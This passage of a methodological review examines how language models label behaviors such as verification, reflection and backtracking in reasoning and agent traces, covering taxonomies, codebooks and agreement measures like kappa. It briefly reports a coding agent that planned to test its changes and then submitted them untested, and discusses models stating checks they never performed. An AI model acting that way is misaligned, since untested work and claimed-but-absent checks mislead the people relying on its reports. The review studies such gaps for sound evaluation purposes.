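- **Adaptive search:** changing the search strategy in response to earlier results.
- **Error recovery:** recognizing and correcting a mistake made in an earlier step.

This design is weak because every success came from one model and every failure from the other. Any habit that Gemini has and Qwen lacks will look like a cause of success, even if it makes no difference to the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also generated the explanations of why its own traces were better. The four-model comparison mentioned in the first section does not remove this doubt, because two of the four models had supplied the original pairs.

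The researchers' own training data allow a fairer comparison because all the traces came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For web tasks, Jin and colleagues report how often each behavior appeared in a random sample of these traces, 40% of which were correct, and in a set of only correct traces.

| Behavior | Random sample of traces | Correct traces only |
|---|---|---|
| Information verification | 71.7% | 85.7% |
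| Authority evaluation | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| Adaptive search | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Error recovery | 36.2% | 28.0% |

Within this one model, information verification and authority evaluation were more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Adaptive search was about equally common in both, and error recovery was less common in correct traces, probably because they contained fewer errors to recover from. On a second set of questions, which required combining several facts, only information verification was more common in correct traces, and only slightly.

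Error recovery could still be useful whenever an error occurs, and the team's later experiments in training models on such traces test the value of the behaviors more directly. But the comparison of 500 pairs cannot show that all four behaviors distinguish success from failure. It would have been better to derive them by pairing a successful and a failed trace from the same model on the same question. The team later sampled ten Gemini traces per question, so it probably had the traces to do this.

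### Broader taxonomies for agents

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy meant to cover agents of every kind. It has 10 top-level actions, such as planning, retrieval and evaluating, which divide into 46 subactions and 120 narrower categories.

It combines the two routes. The first version came from CoALA, an existing theoretical framework for language agents. The researchers then gathered 565 sentences describing what agents do from 20 published papers. A language model proposed a category for each sentence, and six of the researchers accepted, renamed or rejected the proposals.

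The taxonomy comes from researchers' descriptions of agents, not from traces. Papers tend to describe what a system's designers intended, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions can omit low-level behaviors that appear only in traces. For example, a paper may report that its agent "reflects" without mentioning that the agent reruns the same failing command five times.

In one real trace labeled with the taxonomy, a coding agent remarked that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the changes untested. The first remark was accurately labeled "Plan verification step" at the narrowest level, but it counts as evaluating at the top level. A plot of only the ten top-level actions would therefore show evaluation in a trace whose main fault was that the agent tested nothing.

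*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds its taxonomies from the traces. Grounded theory is a method from the social sciences in which researchers label individual incidents, group the labels into categories, and keep revising the categories against new data. They stop at "saturation", when new data no longer produce new categories.

AutoTraceGT uses a language model for each step of building a codebook. The first model reads a trace and attaches short labels to events in it, each with a location and a quotation. The next groups the labels from a batch of 30 traces into categories. Another compares these with the existing categories and decides whether to add, merge, split or flag each one. Once few categories are being added, a last model writes an account of how the categories fit together. With GPT-5-mini, a complete codebook cost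 between $0.74 and $1.91.

Lu and colleagues report that these codebooks recover 75.0% of the failure modes that human experts had identified in simulated household tasks, 73.7% in general research questions and 90.9% in online shopping. Only these three of their six trace collections had expert annotations, and together they contained 200 traces, all of failed attempts. GPT-5 judged whether each expert category had a counterpart in the codebook.

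Two graduate students then judged 100 pairs of categories without seeing GPT-5's decisions. They agreed with it fairly well, and where they disagreed, they had usually found a match that GPT-5 had rejected, so GPT-5 did not accept too many matches on this sample. The percentages do not fit the number of expert categories in the same table. For the household tasks, 75.0% of 15 would be 11.25 categories. Lu and colleagues may have counted the categories differently for the two figures, so the range is best read as approximate.

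The iterative procedure did better than a single pass, in which the same model read as many traces as would fit in one prompt and recovered 55–64% of the expert categories. AutoTraceGT also found categories that the experts had not listed, such as the agent announcing a new plan and then carrying on as before. An annotator who looks only for phrases such as "let me try something else" would mislabel this as backtracking.

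### What a good definition contains

A one-line definition leaves the annotator to settle the difficult cases. Li and colleagues' guidelines for each of their 28 elements have five parts: a definition based on the research literature, concrete signs of the element in text, a scoring scale, worked examples with explanations, and a requirement to mark the exact passage. The scale runs from 0 for absent through 1 for partially present to 2 for present. The annotator can score a doubtful case as 1, and researchers can later decide whether to count it.

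A codebook also needs exclusion rules for text that resembles the behavior but does not count. For example, Xiang and colleagues do not count a "check" on the way to the answer as verification. The invented entries below show how such rules might look for two behaviors. The line numbers refer to the example trace in the first section.

| Part of the entry | Verification | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
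| Definition | The model tests a result it has obtained against a condition the result should meet. | The model abandons an approach that has failed and tries another. |
| Typical signs | It substitutes the answer into the problem or recalculates it by another method. | It rejects the current approach and begins a different one. |
| Does not count | A calculation needed to reach the answer; a plan to check that the model does not carry out | A correction that leaves the approach unchanged; a new approach that the model announces but does not try |
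| Example | Line 9, which tests the answer 40 | Line 2, which replaces factoring with a search |
| Near miss | Line 1, which calculates a discriminant | Lines 6 and 7, which repair a tool call |

Near misses are especially useful because they show where the behavior ends. Without the near miss for backtracking, an annotator could reasonably label every repaired tool call as a change of approach, and the backtracking count would rise whenever a model made more coding mistakes.

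Gao and colleagues found some evidence that boundary rules help annotators agree. Two of them independently assigned categories to 15 sentences and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for subactions. The two then discussed their disagreements for about an hour and a half and wrote explicit boundary rules. On 20 new sentences, kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions.

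The improvement is encouraging, but the samples are tiny, and the two researchers had also learned how each other thought. A stricter test would give the written rules to people who had missed the discussion, because a language model also has only the codebook.

### When is a label wrong?

Whether a label is correct can depend on how the behavior is defined, as an example from Liu and colleagues' study of self-reflection shows. A model considers the number 496, finds that it is not a multiple of 3, and moves on to 492, which becomes its answer. GPT-4o-mini labeled the response as self-reflection, but Liu and colleagues call this a false positive.

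They have a good reason, since the model is trying candidates until one fits and never looks back at its earlier reasoning. Yet Gandhi and colleagues gave "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" as an example of verification. The model there also compares a candidate with a requirement and rejects it. An annotator that had learned from this example could reasonably label the rejection of 496 as verification.

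| Definition | Does rejecting 496 count? |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection, as Liu and colleagues apply it | No, because the model does not reconsider earlier work |
| Verification, following Gandhi and colleagues' example | Yes, because a candidate fails a required condition |
| Verification as a check of a step or conclusion against set criteria (Li and colleagues) | Probably, with divisibility by 3 as the criterion |
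| Verification only after the model has derived an answer (Xiang and colleagues) | No, because 496 was never the answer |
| Backtracking as a change of approach | No, because the model goes on testing numbers |

The annotator's label for the same text is correct under some of these definitions and wrong under others. An annotator's reported error rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the codebook that the human annotators used.

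Whether verification should include testing candidates depends on the task. In Countdown, testing candidates is the main way to check anything, so excluding it would remove most of the verification. On other problems, including it can make the trend over training misleading. Suppose a model tests ten candidates per problem early in training and only three later, because it has learned to start closer to the answer. Its verification count falls from ten to three, even if it never checked a final answer at either point.

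A safer codebook would give "tests a candidate" and "checks an answer" separate labels. Researchers can add the two counts later for a broad measure of verification, but splitting a single label would require annotating the traces again.

### How many categories?

Theory settled the number for Li and colleagues, whose 28 elements are the ones they selected from the literature. In bottom-up work, someone has to decide how far to merge. Venhoff and colleagues made this decision by measurement. They built taxonomies of 5 to 50 categories for each of nine models and had language models score every taxonomy on three properties:

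- **Consistency:** whether a language model can use the titles and descriptions to sort sentences into the right categories.
- **Completeness:** how confidently it can assign sentences to them.
- **Independence:** what share of the category pairs differ clearly in meaning.

The combined score rose with the number of categories but leveled off at around 10 to 20. For some individual models it leveled off sooner, and the final taxonomies had 5 to 15 categories. Belkhiter and colleagues cite the 10 to 20 range to support their own choice of 13, although they had reached that number by merging labels by hand.

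AutoTraceGT runs until saturation, which it defines as two consecutive rounds in which additions make up less than 20% of the changes to the codebook. That threshold is a choice, and new categories may still be appearing when the run ends. The number of categories also depends on the instructions and the model. On a collection of coding traces, GPT-5-mini produced 20 categories when the prompt told it to prefer merging, and 26 when the prompt treated merging and adding equally. Gemini 3 Flash typically produced 11.

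These differences suggest that traces do not contain a fixed number of behaviors. The sensible number of categories depends on the purpose. A behavior curve needs categories narrow enough to interpret and common enough to measure. When Belkhiter and colleagues applied their taxonomy to Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, exploration accounted for only about 1% of the labels, so a small sample from each checkpoint would give a very uneven curve for exploration. A taxonomy with several levels, such as Act-ONOMY, lets researchers combine rare categories, but they then lose distinctions such as between planning a test and running it.

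### Does an induced taxonomy transfer?

A taxonomy that fits one set of traces may omit what matters in another. When Lee and colleagues repeated their procedure on tests of instruction following and safety, they found criteria that had not appeared in mathematics and science. One concerned how well the model understood the user, and another contrasted preventing risks with engaging with them.

Lu and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task. Codebooks that the same language model built from different samples of one collection had a median similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical. The median was 0.79 when the collection, the language model or both differed. The method is fairly repeatable within a task, but its categories are partly specific to that task.

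Belkhiter and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether labels transfer to a new model on the same kind of task. They had GPT-4o-mini label the steps in mathematics traces from Phi-4-reasoning and a Qwen3 model, neither of which had been used to build their taxonomy. They then trained small classifiers to reproduce four of the labels. The classifiers mostly did well, which shows that GPT-4o-mini applied those labels consistently to the new models' text.

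However, the classifiers' performance doesn't show that the 13 categories are complete. The classifiers learned only the labels that GPT-4o-mini had assigned, so they could have performed just as well even if Phi-4 had a habit that the categories missed. A more direct test is to look for behaviors that fit no category. Gao and colleagues did this with sentences from seven papers they had set aside and found no new top-level actions. This supports Act-ONOMY's broad categories, at least for descriptions in research papers.

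Checkpoints from a single training run raise the same problem, because a model's behavior can change considerably during training. A codebook based only on early traces may have no category for a behavior that develops later. Researchers can reduce this risk by building the codebook from traces of early, middle and late checkpoints, and by including an "other" category for behavior that does not fit. Once the definitions are final, researchers should apply the same codebook to every checkpoint. If the "other" category grows during training, the codebook is probably missing a behavior the model has learned.

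## How well do the labels agree with human annotators?

Even with a good codebook, a model may not apply the definitions as intended. Researchers usually test this by having people label some of the same traces and comparing their labels with the model's. Published agreement ranges from near-perfect to no better than chance, partly because researchers set up the comparison in different ways.

### Measuring agreement

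Zhao and colleagues publish enough detail about their agent traces for readers to work through the calculations. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, label each step using the ten top-level actions of the Act-ONOMY taxonomy. The model picked out up to three short quotes per step and gave each one a label. A person also labeled 56 steps from eight traces. A step counts as planning if at least one of its quotes is labeled planning.

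The person found planning in 11 steps and the model found it in 22. The published kappa for planning, 0.22, is only possible if seven of those steps were the same, which fixes the other numbers:

| | Annotator: planning | Annotator: no planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: planning** | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| **Person: no planning** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 22 | 34 | 56 |

Raw agreement is the share of units on which both make the same decision. Here it is 37 of 56 steps, or 66%.

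Two annotators who labeled steps at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses the label. If the person and the model had kept their own rates but chosen steps at random, both would have applied the planning label to 11/56 × 22/56 = 7.7% of steps and both would have omitted it from 45/56 × 34/56 = 48.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 56.5%. Observed agreement was 66.1%, so kappa is (0.661 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.22, or about a fifth of the possible improvement over chance.

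Kappa treats both annotators alike, whereas precision and recall treat the human labels as correct and separate two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, here 7 of 22, or 32%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 7 of 11, or 64%. The model found most of the planning steps but also applied the label to 15 steps that the person did not, so it counted twice as many planning steps as the person did.

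Some papers combine precision and recall into a single F1 score, which is high only if both are high. Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.45 over all ten actions and 0.30 for the 46 narrower subactions, where 1 would be perfect.

### Why raw agreement misleads for rare behaviors

The table below gives the same calculation for the other labels. The step counts and kappas come from Zhao and colleagues, and the overlap and raw agreement are calculated from them.

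| Label | Steps, person | Steps, annotator | Steps, both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 4 | 86% | 0.43 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 7 | 66% | 0.22 |
| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0 | 77% | 0.00 |
| Reflection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 86% | −0.06 |
| Evaluate | 7 | 9 | 0 | 71% | −0.16 |

The person marked six of the 56 steps as reflection, and the model marked two. The published kappa of −0.06 implies that they marked none of the same steps, since even one shared step would have raised kappa to 0.21. They still agreed on 48 steps (86%), because neither marked those as reflection. A model that never used the label would have agreed with the person on 50 steps (89%).

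Retrieval has the same raw agreement as reflection, but for retrieval the model found four of the 11 cases the person labeled and added only one of its own. Reporting only raw agreement would make the two labels look equally trustworthy.

The result for evaluation is worse. The person marked seven steps and the model nine, and the kappa is again possible only if they never marked the same step. Raw agreement is still 40 of 56 steps, or 71%. These failures are worrying for anyone interested in whether models check and correct their work, because evaluation and reflection are the closest of the ten actions to those behaviors.

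Pooling all 560 decisions (56 steps times ten labels) gives a kappa of 0.30, which hides the differences between labels. Readers can see those differences only because Zhao and colleagues published the results for each label.

The check is also very small. With only one human annotator, we can't tell whether the model or the person applied the codebook wrongly when they disagree. The 56 steps come from only eight traces, so one unusual trace could affect several of them. The model found none of the six cases of reflection, but six cases are too few to estimate recall. Its true recall could still be as high as 46%, using a 95% confidence interval and treating the steps as independent. The model may therefore be able to recognize reflection, though this check provides no evidence that it can.

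### Stable labels can still be wrong

Before using the labels to describe the models' lasting traits, Zhao and colleagues tested whether each measure was stable. For every combination of model and task with at least five traces, they randomly split the traces into two halves and averaged the measure in each half. They then correlated the two sets of averages and adjusted for the halves being smaller than the full sample. The result is called split-half reliability, and 1 means that the halves match perfectly.

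The share of quotes labeled as reflection had a split-half reliability of 0.90, above the 0.70 that Zhao and colleagues required. But in the human check, the person and the model never agreed on this label.

These results are compatible because a measurement can give repeatable results (reliability) without measuring what its name suggests (validity). Suppose an annotator labels every "Hmm" as reflection. If one model writes "Hmm" often and another rarely does, the label will reliably separate the two models in any sample of traces, but only by measuring how often they write "Hmm".

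The doubtful labels also affect the study's conclusions. The two measures most closely tied to its "planful" trait are how often planning follows a step labeled as evaluation and how often it follows one labeled as reflection. Both measures partly depend on how much a model plans overall, so the trait may still capture a real difference between models. But interpreting it as planning after evaluation or reflection would need better evidence for the labels.

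If a curve for verification is smooth and looks similar across three training runs, the language model is probably responding to something consistent in the traces. Finding out whether that something is verification requires comparing the model's labels with human labels.

### A codebook refined until people agreed

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* They built SeekBench, a collection of 190 labeled traces with more than 1,800 steps from agents that answer questions by searching for information. It is mainly meant to measure how agents handle evidence, including whether they recover from poor search results.

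Three experts labeled the traces independently over three rounds. The team then measured agreement on each field of the codebook. Of the fields with a kappa below 0.5, it dropped those that were rare or ambiguous and merged those that overlapped, reducing 12 candidate fields to eight. The team also had GPT-5 write difficult cases to test the boundaries between labels, such as a reasoning step that contains both a factual claim and a plan.

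With the finished codebook, the experts reached an average kappa of 0.811. Three language models applied it and agreed with the experts nearly as well, with kappas of 0.693 for GPT-4.1, 0.731 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.754 for GPT-5.

These kappas are more than twice the pooled 0.30 for the agent traits. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
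|---|---|---|
| Origin of the labels | General taxonomy for all kinds of agents | Codebook developed on search traces |
| Choices | Ten actions, then 46 subactions | A few values per field |
| Text to label | Up to three quotes chosen from a step | A step already sorted into reasoning, search or evidence |
| Labels with low agreement | Kept | Removed or merged |
| Annotator | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5 |

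Neither study varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. The broad categories are probably not the whole problem, because two of Act-ONOMY's designers agreed well on them after writing boundary rules. However, they were labeling single sentences from research papers, whereas an annotator labeling a trace step first has to decide which passages represent separate behaviors. In the 56 steps, the person picked out 131 passages and GPT-OSS-120B picked out 140, but they could have picked different ones.

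The SeekBench definitions are also more concrete. A reasoning step counts as "grounded" only if a passage in the search results supports every factual claim in it. Some search labels are almost mechanical to apply. An "initial query" is the first one in the chain, and a "repeat query" is the same as the previous one. A human and a model will rarely disagree about these labels, which raises the average kappa.

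Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, found even higher agreement for labels tied closely to actions. They divided the work of coding agents into exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). The command usually determines the label. For example, searching files is exploration, editing source code is implementation, and running tests is verification. Five software engineers and two language models labeled 200 actions, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.933. Because two of the seven annotators were models, this figure doesn't measure agreement between people alone.

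The labels in the main *AGENTLENS* analysis come from fixed rules instead of a language model. These rules matched the annotators' consensus on 93.8% of the 192 actions where the seven annotators reached one. If we count the other eight actions as errors, accuracy is 90%. Most of the disagreements concerned agents that read a file after starting to edit code. The agent might be checking its change or looking for the next thing to fix, and we can't tell which from the command alone. Labels for behaviors in written reasoning depend on purpose much more often, so they should be harder to agree on.

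Removing difficult labels also makes agreement look better. Removing them is sensible, because results based on a label that experts can't apply consistently would mean little. But the average then covers only the remaining labels, so a kappa of 0.811 isn't evidence of agreement on the discarded behaviors. In SeekBench, the prompt for the language models includes a "critique and correction" category, which is close to reflection, but the paper's measures of reasoning quality cover only the other three types of reasoning.

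Agreement is also likely to be lower on new traces because the experts developed the codebook on the 190 traces and apparently measured their final agreement on the same collection. By the third round, they had already seen these traces and had presumably discussed many of the difficult cases.

### Comparing the annotator with people

No annotator can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves, so to judge an annotator's kappa, we need to know how well two people agree on the same task.

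*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when a user disputes their answer. One label records whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. The annotator, Llama 3.3 70B, reached a kappa of only 0.52 with an expert who labeled 320 responses. A second expert independently labeled 100 of those responses and reached a kappa of 0.54 with the first.

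On these figures, the annotator is about as good as another person, and the codebook seems to be the weak point. "Maintained" and "modified" are hard to tell apart when a model keeps its claim but softens it. When Alnasser and colleagues merged these two categories, and merged "abandoned" with "replaced", both kappas rose to 0.67.

However, the same paper also reports that the two experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses they both labeled, and the annotator chose their shared label for only 31 of those 69 (44.9%), even though these should be the clearer cases. Even if it had matched the first expert on all 31 remaining responses, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62 of the 100, fewer than the second expert's 69. The kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 look so similar partly because they come from samples of different sizes. With the merged categories, the annotator matched the experts' shared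 label 85.2% of the time.

A fair comparison gives people and the language model the same traces and the same information. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, a test of agents that work with images and tools, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three experts the same instructions, completion criteria and database changes that the language model received. The experts independently judged whether the agent had completed its task in each of 100 traces. They were judging success rather than behavior, but the same design would suit behavior labels. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.782. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the annotator chosen for the benchmark, had a kappa of 0.709 with their majority vote.

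Ma and colleagues also tested three other annotators, and the results show why kappa alone is not enough. The majority vote was that the agents had succeeded in 44 of the 100 traces.

| Annotator | Kappa | Successes missed | Failures passed | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.709 | 12 of 44 | 2 of 56 | 34% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.741 | 3 of 44 | 10 of 56 | 51% |

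Claude and Qwen have similar kappas, but Claude underestimates the success rate by ten percentage points and Qwen overestimates it by seven. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, so anyone using labels to estimate how often something happens also needs precision and recall.

A language model can agree with the human reference better than people agree with each other. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) had two people rate the success of each session from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation between their ratings, which measures agreement for numerical scores, was 0.50. It was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings and the human reference.

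This doesn't mean that the model was a better judge than either person. The reference was the average of the two human ratings, and the two people settled large differences by discussion. Both steps remove some of each person's errors, so the model was compared with a more consistent target than either person was. For a fairer comparison, researchers can measure the model's agreement with each person separately.

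A weaker check is to show people the annotator model's label and ask whether it is reasonable. The four judges in Lee and colleagues' study did something similar. People who see a plausible label first may accept it without considering alternatives. They also rarely notice behaviors that the annotator missed, since those behaviors have no label to object to.

### Keeping test data separate

Researchers usually try several prompts and models before choosing an annotator. If they use the same human labels to choose the annotator and to measure its accuracy, the reported accuracy will tend to be too high.

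Baumann and colleagues' procedure is otherwise unusually thorough. Two people first revised the codebook until they agreed on ten items. They then labeled 90 more independently and discussed every disagreement, which gave 100 reference labels for each task. The tasks involved labeling users and sessions, for example by what a programmer wanted from a prompt or whether the programmer was objecting to the agent's work. For each task, the team tested 9 to 11 models with two to four versions of the labeling prompt, scored them all against the same 100 labels, and generally chose the best.

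When the combination of model and prompt with the highest score is chosen, some of its advantage is luck. If 20 combinations all had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 78% on average on 100 items. In practice, combinations tend to make mistakes on the same items, so the exaggeration is usually smaller but doesn't disappear.

The rankings are uncertain too. In labeling the programmers' intentions, Qwen3.5-27B came first with 76% and GPT-5-mini second with 74%, a difference of two items that a new sample could easily reverse. The choice between them matters little, since they would probably do about equally well. The problem is that the 76% is also the only estimate of the chosen annotator's accuracy.

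To label objections to the agent's work, *SWE-chat* used the second-best model because the best would have cost much more. The model's yes-or-no decision matched the reference label 79% of the time, while two people had agreed on that decision 94% of the time. *SWE-chat* used these less accurate labels to estimate that users object in about 46% of turns. That estimate could still be close to the truth if the errors in each direction roughly cancel out, but we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether they do.

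The remedy is to split the human labels, using one part to tune the prompt and choose the model, and the other to test the final annotator once. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *BIASTRACE*, a study of how reasoning leads to socially biased answers. Their labels include unsupported assumptions about a social group and "overthinking", which covers repeated second-guessing and returning to the same answer options more than three times. They compared annotators and prompts on 21 traces and set aside 86 for the final test, although they give the total as 100, not 107.

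The chosen annotator, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached kappas from 0.30 to 0.84 on six labels. The team dropped two others with kappas below 0.3. One of these, "unresolved", had an accuracy of 77% but a kappa of 0.07, another case where raw agreement is misleading. However, these results cover all the human labels, including those for the traces used for tuning. Including the tuning traces partly defeats the purpose of the split, though the effect is probably modest because they make up only about a fifth of the total.

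The revised codebook also needs to be tested on traces that the annotators haven't seen. Before labeling the main sample, two of the researchers labeled 12 traces, refined the definitions, and measured their agreement again on the same 12. Kappa for "meta reflection", meaning that the model questions the intent or framing of the task, rose from 0.00 to 1.00. But the researchers had already discussed these traces and could easily have remembered what they decided about each one.

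The choice of test traces also affects the result. Ramineni and colleagues deliberately drew about 80% of their human-labeled traces from wrong answers, even though the two models that wrote them were wrong only about 10% of the time. This is a reasonable way to find enough examples of rare behaviors. But kappa and precision both depend on how common a behavior is in the sample. Consider an annotator that finds 90% of true cases and correctly leaves 90% of the other traces unlabeled:

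| True share of traces with the behavior | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.43 |

The annotator is the same in both rows, but when the behavior is rare, mistakes on the many traces without it outnumber the few true cases. A kappa from a sample rich in the behavior can therefore overstate agreement on the full dataset. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful here because a change in how common the behavior is does not by itself change them.

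### What published studies report

Ramineni and colleagues criticize earlier research on biased reasoning for using unvalidated labels at scale, or labels with kappas below 0.3. Validation varies just as much in the studies of reasoning and tool use discussed so far. The table below is only a selection, so it can't show how common each practice is.

| Study | Annotator | Unit | Human sample | People | Result |
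|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Step | 56 steps from 8 traces | 1 | Pooled kappa 0.30 |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 | Step | 190 traces | 3 | Kappa 0.69–0.75; between people 0.81 |
| Ramineni and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole trace | About 100 traces | 2 | Kappa 0.30–0.84 for the labels kept |
| Alnasser and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Response to an objection | 320 responses, 100 of them labeled twice | 2 | Kappa 0.52–0.78; between people 0.52–0.69 |
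| Ma and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Whole trace, for task success | 100 traces | 3 | Kappa 0.71; between people 0.78 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Best or cheapest good model for each task | User prompt or session | 100 items per task | 2 | Accuracy 67–76% for intent, objections and user type |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Fixed rules | Single action | 200 actions | 5, plus 2 language models | Accuracy 93.8% where annotators reached consensus |
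| Lee and colleagues | Language model | Response | 25 responses per person | 4 | People found 92–97% of the analyses reasonable |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Response | Examples of errors | Not a formal test | Keyword list used as a second detector |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Response | Labeled traces that the researchers read | Not a formal test | No count of correct labels |
| Gandhi and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Whole trace | None reported | None reported | No comparison with human labels |

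The labels in the last three studies may be accurate, but the papers don't let readers estimate how accurate they are. Comparing two automatic detectors, as Liu and colleagues did, can't reveal a mistake that both make. Measuring agreement between two language models has the same limitation.

Even the formal tests are mostly small. In a test of 100 traces, a behavior that occurs in 10% of them gives only ten true cases for estimating recall. If the model finds eight of the ten, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. To measure recall for a rare behavior, researchers need either a much larger random sample or one that includes extra traces likely to show the behavior, with an adjustment for how they chose those traces.

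The human-labeled sample should also resemble the traces the annotator will later label. Ramineni and colleagues validated their annotator on traces from two Qwen3 models, then used it to label about 251,000 traces. Half of these came from GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort, compared with roughly 450 for the Qwen models. The kappas for Qwen traces provide little evidence about how reliable labels such as overthinking are in such short text. The same problem can arise when researchers track a behavior during training but people label traces only from the final checkpoint, because the model may have written quite differently at the start.

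## Does a verification label mean that anything was checked?

Human annotators and a labeling model can agree to label "I have double-checked this" as verification even if the model that wrote the sentence checked nothing. Their agreement shows only that they apply the codebook in the same way. To find out whether a check took place, an annotator has to look for the actual comparison, recalculation or tool call.

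A trace can contain a stated check, an enacted check, both, or neither. The invented examples below all concern the answer 40 in the example trace.

| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated and enacted | "Check: 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 × 41, so the value is not prime." |
| Stated only | "I have checked this and it is right." |
| Enacted only | The model calls `isprime(1681)`, receives `False` and gives its answer without comment. |
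| Neither | "The answer is 40." |

An annotator that relies on wording would count the empty claim as a check and miss the silent tool call.

The wording can mislead in real traces too. In one solution printed by Zeng and colleagues, Mistral-Small-24B both states a check and carries it out. It tries b = 0, works out the matching value of a, substitutes it into a second equation and finds that the equation does not hold. In another solution, which they present as explicit verification, DeepSeek-Math-7B writes "Let's check", then calculates two numbers for the first time and tests whether they are prime. The problem asks about those numbers, so the model is still solving it rather than checking a result.

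### When a model stops announcing its checks

Late in its Countdown training, the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues studied stopped commenting on its attempts. Here are two invented solutions, one in each style, for the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32:

- With comments: "30 − 25 + 3 × 4 = 17, which is too low. (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23, which is still too low. (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32, which matches the target."
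- Without comments: "30 − 25 + 3 × 4 = 17. (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23. (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32."

Both solutions contain the same three attempts. An annotator that counts sentences comparing a result with the target would find three checks in the first and none in the second. Gandhi and colleagues' definition can lead to this error because it identifies verification by text that compares an outcome with the problem's requirements. They don't say how many late solutions omitted such comparisons or how GPT-4o-mini labeled those solutions, so we can't tell how much this error affected their counts.

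The silent solution still contains evidence of checking. The model continued after 17 and 23 and stopped at 32, which it could hardly do reliably without comparing each result with the target. In Countdown, a program can test for this by calculating the value of every attempt and recording whether the model stops at the first one that reaches the target. If a model often stopped at wrong values or continued past right ones, it probably wasn't checking them. This test is harder to apply elsewhere because most problems don't state the number the answer has to match.

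### What announced checks find

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined how often a model's checks find an error. They collected four reasoning models' solutions to four sets of math problems, split each solution into steps at line breaks, and had GPT-5 label the steps in two stages.

GPT-5 first labeled each step as a reflection or not. The prompt required explicit reference to the model's own reasoning, such as "I should check", and excluded steps that mainly calculate. Reflections often made up a third or more of the steps. For every model, they were most common on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME competition problems in the same study.

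GPT-5 then read each reflection with the surrounding lines and sorted it into one of three types, or answered that it could not classify it:

- A corrective recheck finds an error in an earlier result and replaces it with a correct one.
- A confirmatory recheck tests an earlier result and leaves it unchanged.
- A rethink changes the strategy or considers another one.

For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40–58% of reflections, depending on the problem set, and about 85–95% of those rechecks were confirmatory. Long and colleagues report that confirmatory rechecks also far outnumbered corrective ones in the other three models.

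One human expert independently labeled 1,000 of the reflections:

| Human label | GPT-5: corrective | GPT-5: confirmatory | GPT-5: rethink | GPT-5: could not classify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective recheck | 47 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 54 |
| Confirmatory recheck | 1 | 369 | 17 | 41 | 428 |
| Rethink | 0 | 4 | 471 | 43 | 518 |

GPT-5 agreed with the expert on 88.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.81. In 89 of the 113 disagreements, GPT-5 declined to classify a step that the expert classified. Long and colleagues say that most disagreements were between similar categories, such as corrective and confirmatory rechecks, but the table contains only two of that kind. Apart from the unclassified steps, GPT-5 mostly confused confirmatory rechecks with rethinks. The disagreements hardly affect the main finding, since about 89% of rechecks were confirmatory by either set of labels.

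However, the expert saw only steps that GPT-5 had already marked as reflections, so the test doesn't show how many checks the first stage missed. That stage counts a silent recalculation as ordinary calculation, so the 85–95% figure describes only stated checks. A model that had learned to check silently, as Qwen apparently did, would seem to reflect very little.

The prompt also defines "confirmatory" broadly, as any recheck that leaves the result unchanged, even if it misses an error or tests the wrong thing. A recheck that approves a wrong sum gets the same label as one that confirms a correct sum, so we can't treat the share of confirmatory rechecks as the share that were unnecessary.

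The share also depends on the procedure. For a later experiment, Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label about 10,000 rechecks, and about 30% of them identified or corrected an error, at least twice the share in the first analysis. The researchers used different problems this time and discarded unclear cases, but they don't say what caused the gap.

### Comparing successive answers

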